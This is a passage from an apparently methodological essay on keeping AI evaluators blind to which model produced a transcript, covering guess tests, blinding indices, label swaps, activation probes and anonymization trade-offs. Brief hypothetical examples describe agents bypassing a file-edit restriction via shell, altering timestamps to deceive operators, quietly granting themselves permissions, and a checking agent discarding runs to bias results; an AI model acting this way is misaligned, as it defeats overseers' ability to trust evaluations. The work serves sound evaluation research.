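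The weak point in this calculation is *δ*, which may be quite different for a guess than for a label. An evaluator may have little confidence in its guess, whereas it has no particular reason to doubt a label. A label is also part of the instructions, so an evaluator could reasonably take it as a sign that the tester considers the source relevant. Both differences would make a guess affect verdicts less than a label does.

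But a guess could also affect the verdict more than a label does. A line stating that Claude wrote the transcript makes the risk of favoritism obvious, and a model that has learned to be impartial may correct for it. It might not correct for a vague sense, created by a familiar style, that the transcript is well reasoned. Claude Opus 4.6's near-neutral scores on labeled transcripts are compatible with either possibility.

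The calculation also leaves out bias that involves no guess. In Li and colleagues' experiments, judges favored models trained on the judges' own answers, even though they couldn't recognize those models. Scores could therefore be biased even if *q* were zero. A label swap can't detect this bias because it compares the same text under different labels, and any advantage from the text's style is the same under both.

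## How to test whether the blind held

A label swap shows how much an evaluator's scores would change if it knew the source. The tester also has to find out whether a blinded evaluator knew the source. Medical researchers have the same problem, and they usually run a guess test, which asks patients which treatment they think they received. According to *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials*, there is no established way to word the question or to analyze the answers.

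### Guess tests and blinding indices

In the example of checkpoints A and B, the tester could ask, "Did this transcript come from the model before or after safety training, and how sure are you?" The question reveals the two conditions, so the tester should ask it only after the evaluator has given its last score.

Bang's blinding index summarizes the answers for one arm of an experiment:

(correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

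The index is 1 if every guess is correct, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every guess is wrong. Here is a hypothetical result for A and B:

| Transcripts | Guessed A | Guessed B | Don't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from A | 40 | 45 | 15 | −0.05 |
| 100 from B | 25 | 60 | 15 | 0.35 |

The evaluator guessed "B" for 60% of B's transcripts but also for 45% of A's, so B's index partly reflects a tendency to answer "B" and, taken alone, exaggerates how well the evaluator recognized B. Only the difference between the two rates, 15 percentage points, can bias the comparison. If the evaluator takes half a point off the harm score of every transcript it attributes to B, B's apparent advantage grows by 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075 points.

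A trial of household water filters in the Democratic Republic of Congo shows why looking at one arm alone can mislead. *Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device* reports that 97 of the 99 respondents with a working filter guessed correctly, an index of 0.96. But 74 of the 93 with a placebo filter also thought they had the real one, so their index was about −0.6. Most people believed they had a working filter whether or not they did. The models that Bai and colleagues tested also tended to answer "GPT" or "Claude", so they would have scored well on any arm that really came from those families.

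By convention, a score between −0.2 and 0.2 on Bang's index counts as random guessing, though some researchers allow up to 0.3. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, call these cutoffs ad hoc and prefer to report the index with its margin of error. One of their examples is a 2023 trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an initial interpretation came from an AI system or a sonographer. For the AI's interpretations, 557 guesses were right, 427 were wrong and 756 answers were "don't know", giving an index of 0.07. The index for the sonographers' interpretations was 0.09, so the cardiologists could barely tell the two sources apart.

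With *k* equally common candidates, a tester can correct the share of right guesses, *p*, for chance:

(*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

This is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 70.4% accuracy among four candidates gives (0.704 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.61. The same accuracy with two candidates would give about 0.41. For two candidates the formula reduces to 2*p* − 1, the same factor that multiplied the evaluator's discount in the earlier examples.

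A blinding index can miss a broken blind when many people answer "don't know". In a hypothetical case from Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, 15 of the 100 people in each arm guess correctly and the other 85 answer "don't know". Bang's index is a reassuring 0.15 in both arms, even though everyone who guessed was right. The older James index is 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect blinding, because it gives "don't know" answers the most weight. The newer simple blinding index leaves out those answers and gives the worst possible result.

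People who answer "don't know" sometimes mean it. In a 1994 trial of cholesterol drugs, researchers pressed participants who had given that answer to guess. Of those who did, 48% of the people on the drug and 44% of those on the placebo thought they had the drug, so they really had little idea which they were taking. An AI evaluator may answer "don't know" because it was trained to be modest, so testers should probably require a guess and use the stated confidence to measure uncertainty.

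Confidence can also reveal a leak that affects only some transcripts. Suppose an evaluator is certain about 25 of 100 transcripts and gets them all right, but guesses at chance on the other 75. Its overall accuracy is about 62%, even though the blind failed completely for a quarter of the transcripts, perhaps because they contained a checkpoint's name.

### When the measured effect reveals the condition

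Asking patients to guess their treatment at the end of a trial can't show whether they inferred it from a side effect or their own recovery, or learned it through a leak, such as a nurse accidentally telling them.

Medical researchers disagree about this objection. The 2001 version of CONSORT, the main set of guidelines for reporting randomized trials, asked researchers to report any evaluation of whether the blinding had succeeded. The 2010 version dropped the request, citing a lack of evidence for the practice and doubts about its validity. By contrast, *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials* argues that drug trials without a guess test miss the chance to assess an important cause of placebo effects. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) describes such checks as important but notes that most trials never measure the quality of blinding.

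The objection applies to A and B. Suppose A refuses 40 of 100 dangerous requests and B refuses 60. An evaluator that sees no file names or dates, and guesses B whenever the model refuses and A otherwise, will be right for 60 transcripts from each checkpoint. Bang's index is then 0.20 in both arms. Both arms would count as "unblinded" under the cutoffs in *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a review of acupuncture trials. The review generally uses this word to mean more correct guesses, not a broken blind.

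But the scores can be biased even without a leak. The evaluator should give a refusal a low harm score because refusing is harmless. If it also guesses that the refusal came from the safety-trained model and takes off another half point, it counts the refusal twice. If 60% of its guesses were right, this would add 0.1 points to B's advantage. The tester therefore still needs to know how often the evaluator guesses correctly, even if the guess test can't identify why.

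Drug researchers can narrow down why patients correctly guess which treatment they got by asking them to guess early, before the drug has had time to work. Similarly, a tester could show a separate copy of the evaluator only the part of each transcript before the dangerous request. If that copy can still tell system A from system B, it is using a cue other than the behavior being scored.

The tester can also compare transcripts with the same outcome. Suppose the evaluator guesses B for 45 of B's 60 refusals (75%) and for 20 of A's 40 refusals (50%). All 100 transcripts are refusals, so refusal itself can't explain the difference. It could come from a leaked date, or from B refusing in a more careful tone, which might itself result from the safety training.

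Comparing A and B only among transcripts that the evaluator attributed to the same checkpoint could remove the real effect along with the bias. In the A/B example, if the evaluator guesses B for every refusal and A for everything else, the "guessed B" group contains only refusals, so a comparison within it can't show that B refuses more often. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* of imperfectly blinded trials sorts participants in a similar way, by the arm they were in and the arm they believed they were in.

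### Why a denial proves little

An evaluator may deny knowing the source, or never mention it, and still let it influence the score. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers and briefly explain why. They labeled each answer with a sentence about its supposed origin. When the labels attributed the first of two stories to a human and the second to an LLM, GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the first story 62% of the time. Neither judge mentioned the labels in any of its explanations.

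Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and six kinds of label:

- **Source:** a human, an LLM, an unknown source or, for factual answers, a human expert
- **Date:** 1950 or 2025
- **Author's age:** old or young
- **Author's gender:** male or female
- **Author's ethnicity:** Black or white
- **Author's education:** educated or uneducated

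The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. They saw each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first story when it had the favored label. The last column is the share of explanations in the education test that mentioned the label.

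| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated | Mentioned education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

These are net changes, so they leave out verdicts that moved in opposite directions and canceled out. Age also affected some judges' verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku favored stories by "old" authors by 29 points. Gender and ethnicity had small, inconsistent effects. On the factual questions, GPT-4o favored an expert over an unknown source by 18 points, compared with 7 for an ordinary human.

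For stories, no judge mentioned the date in more than 5% of its explanations or the source in more than 1.5%. The main exceptions were two open-weight judges on the factual questions. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and education in 58%, while Qwen mentioned the date in 57% and education in 76%. Both still favored the newer answer, by 37 and 32 points respectively, so mentioning the date did not remove its influence.

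A mention doesn't prove influence either. On the factual questions, 46% of Qwen's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. A tester who searched the explanations for mentions of a label would have raised a false alarm about ethnicity and missed most of the effect of source.

Marioriyad and colleagues asked the judges why one answer was better, but not whether the label had mattered, so their results don't show that the judges would have lied about it. The judges are also old by current standards, and they read the source in the prompt instead of inferring it. An evaluator would presumably be even less likely to mention a source it had inferred, since the prompt wouldn't mention the source.

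### Reading the evaluator's activations

If an evaluator's answers don't show what it inferred, its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, might help. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses probes to extract a judge's rating of an answer, so at least some of a judge's assessment of a text can be read from its activations.

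To look for identity inference, a tester could train a probe on the evaluator's activations in sessions where the prompt randomly labels each transcript as coming from A or B. This would train the probe to recognize which system the evaluator believes produced the transcript. The tester could then run the probe on blinded sessions, where it might detect the same belief without a label. It isn't clear whether anyone has tried this on a blinded evaluator.

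Training the probe on the true source of unlabeled transcripts would be simpler but less informative. The activations contain much information about the text, so the probe might succeed because the texts differ, even if the evaluator never uses the difference. To test whether the evaluator uses it, the tester would have to change the part of the activations that the probe reads and see whether the evaluator's score changes.

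Such experiments can produce convincing false results. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that one method for locating causes inside a model detected them even in an untrained model. It describes two common checks: repeating the analysis with arbitrary labels, and repeating it on an untrained network. It also recommends comparing the effect with that of replacing the entire internal state at the same point. All of this requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has for its own flagship but an outside tester usually doesn't.

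### Changing the cues and measuring again

Experiments on the material don't depend on what the evaluator is willing to report. The simplest is to remove one cue at a time and repeat both the guess test and the scoring. In this hypothetical case, B's real advantage is 0.2 points and the evaluator takes half a point off anything it attributes to B:

| What the evaluator sees | Correct guesses | B's apparent advantage |
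|---|---|---|
| Full record | 80% | 0.50 |
| Dates removed | 78% | 0.48 |
| Harness version removed | 79% | 0.49 |
| Both removed | 60% | 0.30 |

Neither cue seems important when removed alone, because the later runs also used the newer version and the evaluator can use either cue in place of the other. Testers should therefore also remove cues in combination, or start with a bare transcript and add cues back one at a time.

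If removing a cue makes the evaluator's guesses about the source less accurate but doesn't change its scores, the cue revealed the source without affecting the verdict. If only the scores change, the cue may have mattered for another reason. For example, a date can help an evaluator judge whether an answer was current. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text from other copies would show whether the editing itself changes the scores. The experiment covers only the cues the tester thought to remove.

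**Random label swaps** need a wide range of material. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gave three judges four of his own texts under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude.md" and the neutral "Document.md". Each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, in random order, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher each judge scored a text with its own family's name than with a rival's:

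| Text | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book extract | −0.56 | −0.14 | +0.04 |
| Article on chess | −0.49 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Exam answer | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.04 | +0.05 |

Sonnet's average of −0.10 combines effects of up to three quarters of a point in opposite directions. A tester who had used only the exam answer would have concluded that Sonnet strongly favors its own name. Repeating each score 152 times made the estimates for these four texts very precise, but provided little evidence about other texts. Popov's second study therefore used 90 texts written by LLMs and at most 12 scores per text for each label. It found some self-preference, but label effects still varied from text to text.

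How the filename reaches the judge also matters. In a small check with the exam answer, the Claude filename raised Sonnet's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when Popov put the name in the prompt. When Sonnet opened an uploaded file instead, the same filename lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. A label swap should therefore use the same setup as the real evaluation.

Placebo labels, like those in the code-review experiment in *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, control for the effect of having any name at all. But they aren't perfectly neutral, because an evaluator may find an invented name suspicious.

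**Decoy conditions** show the evaluator a difference that doesn't exist. The tester could split A's 100 transcripts at random and put half of them in a folder named after B. Apart from chance, any consistent gap in scores between the halves must come from the folder name. In the guess test, the tester could offer a third answer, "checkpoint C", that is never correct. If the evaluator chooses C as often as A or B, it is probably guessing at random. However, an evaluator might notice that a transcript in B's folder behaves like A and treat it differently from a real B transcript.

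These experiments need a measure of ordinary variation, because many evaluators give different scores to the same text on different occasions. *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland) tested whether raters favored models from their own family when they could see identity cues. It found a gap. But for three of the five models whose work it studied, the gap was smaller than the variation in a rater's repeated scores after correcting for how strict each rater was. For the other two, the result was borderline.

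A result of "no effect" means little unless the test could have detected one, which a tester can check by planting a bias of known size. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of demographic bias in LLM decisions, planted a disparity of 0.50 in a set of rankings and recovered 0.48. When it planted a disparity of 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but the margin of error ran from −0.07 to 0.22. Because that range includes zero, the test could easily have missed an effect of that size. In the A/B example, the tester could subtract 0.2 points from the scores of a random half of the transcripts and see whether the analysis detects the difference.

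### Training a classifier on what the evaluator sees

A tester can also train a classifier to identify the system being tested from the evaluator's exact input, including any metadata, tool results and file names. The tester should train and test the classifier on different tasks, so that it can't succeed by memorizing each checkpoint's answers to particular questions. High accuracy shows that the input contains information about the system's identity, but not that the evaluator used it.

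The measured effect can itself reveal the condition, and a second classifier can help distinguish this from other leaks. The tester gives it only the measured behavior, such as whether the model refused and how harmful a human rater found the answer. If this classifier is right 60% of the time and the classifier with the full input is right 85% of the time, much of the information comes from something other than the measured effect. The tester can then remove possible leaks until the gap shrinks.

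Chance-level accuracy from the classifier is weaker evidence that the blind held than 95% accuracy would be that it failed. With only 40 test transcripts, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The evaluator may also have information that a small classifier can't learn from a few hundred examples, such as the fact that a certain phrase became common in models' output after a particular kind of safety training.

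### Label effects created by the rating scale

Even a careful label swap can produce a false result if many scores are near the end of the scale. Suppose the label "safety-trained" makes every transcript seem two points less harmful to the evaluator, whichever checkpoint produced it. The harm scale runs from 1 to 10, so the evaluator can't record anything below 1:

| Typical transcript | Impression without label | Impression with label | Recorded change |
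|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 5 | 3 | 5 to 3 (−2) |
| From B | 2 | 0 | 2 to 1 (−1) |

The tester might calculate a difference in differences, which is the label's effect on A's scores minus its effect on B's. The answer is −1, so the label seems to affect A's scores twice as much. B's scores moved less because they reached the end of the scale, but the tester could wrongly conclude that the evaluator had recognized B's transcripts and so paid less attention to the label. *Systematic Measurement Error on Bounded Scales* explains that a hard limit shifts the average away from its true value and so distorts any estimate of cause and effect based on it.

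In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether models encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, two AI judges ranked the tested models almost identically, but one gave the control conversations an average score of 0.289 and the other 1.207. Of 160 comparisons, 128 were statistically significant with the first judge and only 78 with the second. The researchers attribute the pattern to a floor effect in the second judge's scores. The effect weakened or reversed the results most for Claude models, which had the lowest control scores, so a tester might easily have mistaken it for a bias about Claude.

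One precaution is to choose material that scores near the middle of the scale. Popov deliberately used texts that were "not very good", and every score fell between 2.5 and 6.8. Another precaution is to include answers of known quality. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and incorrect ones 2.32. When the judges could see the right answer, these averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60, which separated good answers from bad ones much better but left almost no room for a favorable label to raise a correct answer's score.

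Testers can also check whether an effect remains away from the ends of the scoring scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that judges' scores fell when the prompt contained an earlier score, and fell more for answers near the top of the five-point scale. Away from the top, scores still fell by an average of 0.227 points, so the scale's upper limit alone couldn't explain the result.

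Averages can mislead even in the middle of the scale, because a judge may use only a few of the scores. Three values made up 76% of Sonnet's scores in Popov's experiment, so a small change in its average mostly means that it gave one of its common scores more often than another. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) instead estimates how the probability of each rating changes, and *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data* (Hole and Ratcliffe, 2025) offers a method for the same kind of data that is easier to use. UK AISI's *Skewed Score* provides a statistical framework for AI graders that lets researchers estimate a grader's biases while analyzing the evaluation results.

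## Removing the cues and what that costs

A tester who finds that the evaluator can guess the source can either remove cues from the material or change the evaluator. Removing a cue may also remove evidence. Renaming a folder removes none, but reducing a long transcript to a few facts may delete the behavior the test was meant to detect. It therefore makes sense to start with the safeguards that lose the least evidence and stop once the evaluator can no longer guess the source.

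### Random names, shuffled order and shifted dates

The easiest safeguard is to copy each run into a folder with a random name, such as "k7q2", and prevent the evaluator from opening the list that matches folder names to systems. This removes direct cues from paths and file names but leaves any system names inside the files. The evaluator loses no evidence. Serial numbers work less well than random names because they preserve the order of the runs.

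Shuffling the transcripts removes the cue that all of one checkpoint's runs come first. When a judge compares two answers, the tester should randomize which one the judge sees first. Scoring each transcript in a separate call keeps the evaluator from grouping them by style, but it also loses some evidence, because a mistake that looks innocent in one run may look deliberate when it appears in ten.

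Deleting dates from a transcript hides when the run took place, but an evaluator may need them to judge whether an agent kept working after an order to stop. The tester can instead shift every date in a transcript by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals between events. Each transcript needs its own shift, because a shared one would preserve any gap between the dates of system A's runs and system B's.

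Shifting the dates leaves other clues to when a run took place, such as software versions and recent events mentioned in the answers. It can also create errors. Suppose an agent correctly reports that a website's security certificate expired yesterday. If the shift changes the date of the run but not the one on the certificate, the report looks false. One solution is to have a program work out such facts from the original record ("certificate expired: yes") before shifting the dates.

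### One log format and one harness

A conversion program can give every record the same layout, rename "Bash" and "exec" to "shell", and drop identifiers that only one company's interface produces. This removes cues about the software but leaves the number and order of the agent's actions, which can identify the model.

The conversion can also remove details that matter for safety. Suppose a harness stops its editing tool from changing a protected file, and the agent changes the file with a shell script instead. If the program records both attempts as "edit", the evaluator can't see that the agent got around a restriction.

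Running every system in the same harness is more thorough, because differences between harnesses never enter the record, though the model's own habits still do. This removes no evidence, but it slightly changes what the test measures. People who use Claude Code get its instructions and permission rules, so a result from a generic harness may not apply to them. This isn't a problem for checkpoints A and B, since the developer would presumably use one harness for both anyway.

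### Hiding names in one place but not another

A model's name can reach an evaluator by several routes, and a tester might block only one of them. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tested what happens in that case. It used the same system for rating political statements that supplied the texts for the later attribution study. Three AI "advocates" (one critical, one balanced and one charitable) score each statement. If they disagree, each sees the other two's scores and reasoning and may revise its own.

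Model names reached the advocates in two ways. A fact-checking model passed its name along with its findings before the first round, and the advocates' names accompanied their scores in the second. Dietrich measured how far each advocate moved toward the average of the other two, first with all names visible and then with some or all of them hidden. There were 30 statements, with five runs of each. In the table, a positive number means that the advocates followed one another more when names were visible:

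| Advocates | Names hidden in the second round only | Names hidden in both places |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.009 | +0.030 |
| All Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| All GPT-5.2 | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 |

A tester who hid only the second-round names would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that names don't matter. Dietrich's explanation is that the two routes have opposite effects, which cancel out. Dietrich repeats this in the attribution paper and calls anonymizing a single channel "actively misleading".

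The numbers only weakly support cancellation. Hiding the second-round names changed almost nothing, so there was no large effect for the fact-checker's name to cancel. None of the differences is statistically significant. Dietrich also ran twice, with identical settings, the condition in which all names were visible. The Gemini advocates averaged 0.407 the first time and 0.469 the second, a difference of 0.062, which is larger than the 0.037 attributed to hiding the names.

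The warning is still sound, because biases can offset each other. Suppose the word "safety" in a folder name lowers B's harm scores by 0.3 points, while a newer software version raises them by 0.2 because it makes the evaluator expect a more capable and more dangerous model. With both cues present, B's harm scores are 0.1 points too low. Removing only the folder name would leave them 0.2 points too high, which is a larger error.

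To detect this, a tester needs to test every combination of hiding and showing the two cues. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of stock analysts' reports, did this. A language model scored the reports with nothing hidden, with only the company's identity hidden, with only anything that revealed the analyst's target price hidden, and with both hidden. Dietrich had no condition that hid only the fact-checker's name, and had to estimate its effect by subtraction.

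Removing labels works best when the label is the only cue. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), copies of one model answered a question, saw their own previous answer and another copy's, and answered again. On medical questions where the two answers differed, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the other copy's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time when the answers were labeled by source. Without the labels, it switched 51.2% of the time and kept its own 48.8%.

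The researchers model the gap between these two rates as

switching rate − keeping rate = [(*b*ₚ − *b*ₛ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)] / *T*

Here *b*ₚ and *b*ₛ are the agent's prior beliefs in the peer's answer and in its own. *w*ₚ and *w*ₛ are the extra weights it gives each answer because of who wrote it, and *T* is a total that turns the result into a difference in probabilities. Removing the labels should make the two weights equal, leaving only the beliefs. For the Qwen model, the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024.

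With the labels removed, the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 64.3% less often, but it also corrected a wrong answer 14.9% less often, which was a small drawback. The experiment was an easy case for anonymization because copies of the same model write alike. Answers from Claude and GPT would still differ in style without the labels.

### Rewriting the answers

To hide a model's style, a tester has to change its words. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) began by replacing just two words with synonyms. Each judge read a long passage, a multiple-choice question and two answers with reasons, one its own and one from another model, then picked the better answer. A third model made the replacements in the judge's own answer.

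The table shows how often four of the judges correctly picked the other model's answer when their own was wrong. The last column covers all questions on which exactly one answer was right:

| Judge | Original wording | Two synonyms | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 points |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3 points |
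| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1 points |

Human raters compared 500 pairs of original and altered answers and found no difference in quality, so this safeguard does little damage to the answers. But three of the four judges still picked their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time, and their ability to recognize their own answers fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

Mahbub and Feng then removed the style cues more thoroughly by having each judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. Self-preference increased instead of falling further. With no difference in style to go by, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with, which was usually their own.

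Rewriting can't fix this, just as blinding can't fix shared mistakes. Some of what Mahbub and Feng measured may not have been self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this setup, Llama 4 Scout's self-preference over DeepSeek-V3 fell from 27.0 to 6.0 points, and the two smallest judges' self-preference fell below zero.

The method carried over to programming somewhat unevenly. A different model rewrote the judges' own faulty programs in another style without changing the programs' behavior. Llama 3.3 70B then correctly preferred GPT-4o's program 50.0% of the time, up from 39.0%, while Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 37.2%.

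A full paraphrase removes more of the style than swapping in two synonyms does, but Sun and colleagues found that a trained classifier can often still identify the model. Paraphrasing also distorts the content more, and Dietrich warns that it may change the meaning. A rewrite might turn "this might work, but I haven't tested it" into "this should work", and a judge of honesty would then score a claim the tested model never made. The rewriting model may also soften dangerous instructions or refuse to repeat them.

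If a tester paraphrases the systems' answers, one model should rewrite all of them, and it should be neither the evaluator nor a system under test. It should leave commands, numbers and quotations unchanged.

### Extracting only the facts the rubric needs

The most intrusive safeguard is to replace the transcript with a short form. For a dangerous request, the form might record whether the model refused, whether it gave instructions that would work, and whether it left out a critical step. The evaluator scores the form and never sees the model's wording.

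Using a form removes nearly all stylistic cues and leaves only the behavior it records, such as refusals, which may still point to B. It also omits anything its designer did not think to ask about. If an agent completes its task but also quietly gives itself extra permissions, the run will look clean on a form with no question about permissions.

Extraction also moves the problem to an earlier stage, because someone has to fill in the form. An AI model that does this from the full transcript has access to all the cues now hidden from the evaluator, and may record a borderline answer as harmless because it infers that B wrote it. The tester should at least not tell the model what the forms are for. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked language models to measure things such as the sentiment of financial texts. When the prompt revealed that the researchers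 would use the results to predict stock returns or earnings, the measurements shifted toward that goal.

The extracting model should also copy the exact passage behind each entry so a person can check the entry. The evaluator shouldn't see these passages, since they contain the original wording.

### What finance researchers lose when they hide company names

Finance researchers have measured the drawbacks of anonymization more carefully than anyone seems to have for AI evaluation. They want to know whether a language model can predict a company's future from a news story or a conference call. If the model's training data includes what happened next, its prediction may draw on that data instead of an analysis of the text, so researchers hide the company's identity.

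Hiding the name can also remove a distraction. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a neutral headline about Google that a model rated as good news until the researchers removed the company's name. General knowledge about the company had interfered with the model's reading of the text. An evaluator's opinion of a famous model might interfere in a similar way.

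A model can often identify a company from a text that doesn't name it. To prevent this, Engelberg and colleagues developed "entity neutering" in 2025. One language model replaces names, dates and figures with placeholders, and a separate model tries to identify the company. If it succeeds, the text is paraphrased and tested again. In tests on short news articles, models identified the company from the neutered text no more often than by chance, and the sentiment of the original and neutered texts agreed more than 90% of the time.

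Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, tested the procedure on conference calls, which are much longer. They allowed up to three rounds of masking and paraphrasing, and compared the result with a simpler program that only replaces names, numbers and places. GPT-4o-mini read each version of 2,488 calls and estimated the probability that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. The last column shows how much the real risk of a downgrade rose when the model's estimate was one standard deviation higher:

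| Version of the call | Company identified | Date identified | Rise in downgrade risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Not applicable | Not applicable | 6.1 points |
| Simple replacement | 66.88% | 6.03% | 4.7 points |
| Entity neutering | 9.04% | 2.81% | 4.9 points |

Both simple replacement and neutering made the estimates about a fifth less informative, but simple replacement still left two thirds of the companies identifiable. Memory is unlikely to explain why estimates from the original text were more informative, because all the calls took place after the model's knowledge cutoff.

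To find out which details had been useful, Wu and colleagues repeated the simple replacement but left one kind of detail in place each time. Keeping either the numbers and dates or the names of people and organizations brought the figure back up to 5.8 points. Keeping places brought it only to 4.9. A name can change what a fact means. Wu and colleagues point out that 10,000 layoffs may be a sign of trouble at a struggling retailer but of discipline at a profitable technology company.

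The researchers also had the model score ten separate credit risks and quote the passage that best supported each score. About 41% of the information lost after anonymization came from the model citing different passages or none. The other 59% came from it citing the same passage but judging it differently. A tester therefore can't assume that an evaluator will use evidence the same way just because the relevant sentence is still in the transcript.

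The model also tended to rate anonymized calls as riskier. The comparison between A and B would still hold if scrubbing raised both harm scores equally, but not if B's answers relied more on the removed context.

Wu and colleagues propose a way to find the documents that anonymization has damaged most, which they call the anonymization gap:

gap = |*A*/*ρ* − *R*|

*R* is the score from the original text and *A* is the score from the anonymized text, each measured in standard deviations from its average. *ρ* is the correlation between the two scores across all documents. If *ρ* is 0.9, *R* is 1.0 and *A* is 0.45, the gap is |0.45/0.9 − 1.0|, or 0.5. The anonymized scores predicted downgrades less well when the gap was large.

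A tester could calculate the gap for A and B without knowing the true outcome, then read the transcripts with the largest gaps. But in an AI evaluation, a large gap could mean that scrubbing removed either evidence or bias. Wu and colleagues could largely rule out remembered outcomes by using recent calls, but an AI tester has no equally simple way to get transcripts without cues.

### When the fingerprint is the behavior under evaluation

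B's refusals can help the evaluator identify the checkpoint, but the rubric also scores them. The same can be true of tone and hedging. If B learned in safety training to refuse politely and suggest a safer alternative, paraphrasing A's and B's refusals to sound alike would remove part of the improvement the developer wants to measure.

Dividing the rubric between evaluators can limit the damage. One evaluator can read a paraphrase or an extracted form of an answer and judge whether it contains usable instructions for a weapon. Another can judge tone from the original wording, and the tester can report the tone score separately, noting that the blind probably failed for it. This works less well for qualities that depend on both content and wording, such as whether an answer is misleading.

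Investigating tampering requires the details that blinding removes. If an agent altered a timestamp to hide when it copied a file, the investigator needs the original timestamps. The investigator also needs model names, because a fallback may mean that a different model wrote part of the answer. Each of the safeguards above could delete evidence that an agent tried to deceive its operators.

The tester can therefore split the work. An unblinded agent gets the raw files and checks that each run is complete, that the right model answered, and that nobody has altered the record. It doesn't score anything. A blinded evaluator then scores scrubbed copies of the runs that passed.

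The unblinded agent can undermine this arrangement in two ways. It might pass on a cue in its notes, as could easily have happened with the summaries Codex wrote for GPT-4o in *Agents' Last Exam*, so it should report only "pass" or "fail" to the evaluator's side. It could also bias the result through the runs it rejects. If it throws out five of B's worst transcripts as "technical failures" and keeps similar ones from A, B will look safer however well the evaluator is blinded. To prevent this, the tester should write the rejection rules before the runs begin and publish the number of rejected runs for each checkpoint.

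If the blinded evaluator notices something that only the raw files can explain, it should record its score before referring the transcript to the unblinded agent. Any later change to the score should appear as a separate, unblinded result.

### Changing the evaluator instead of the material

**An evaluator from another developer** can't favor its own answers or its own maker. Mahbub and Feng recommend, at a minimum, that no model judge its own work. But an outside evaluator may be biased for or against the tested system's maker, which the best models can usually identify. It may also share a style with the tested model if one was trained on the other's outputs. The change would do little for checkpoints A and B, because an outside model can also guess that the more careful one had safety training. The developer would also have to either send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor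 or run an open-weight model itself.

**Several evaluators** can offset one another's biases if those biases differ. In the code-review experiment with false author names, the three reviewers' preferences were nearly unrelated, so averaging their scores would have helped. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the evaluators share. If three evaluators take 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points off transcripts they attribute to a safety-trained model, the average score is still 0.2 points too low.

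Dietrich also recommends mixing models, partly because the mixed advocates agreed in 61% of second rounds, compared with 30% to 45% when all three were the same model. But evaluators can agree because they all noticed the same cue, so more agreement doesn't show that their judgments are more accurate.

**Randomized false labels** make a label swap part of the scoring. The evaluator scores each transcript twice, once labeled "A" and once labeled "B", and the tester averages the two scores. If each label changes every score by a fixed amount, all the checkpoints' averages shift equally, so the labels don't affect the comparison between checkpoints.

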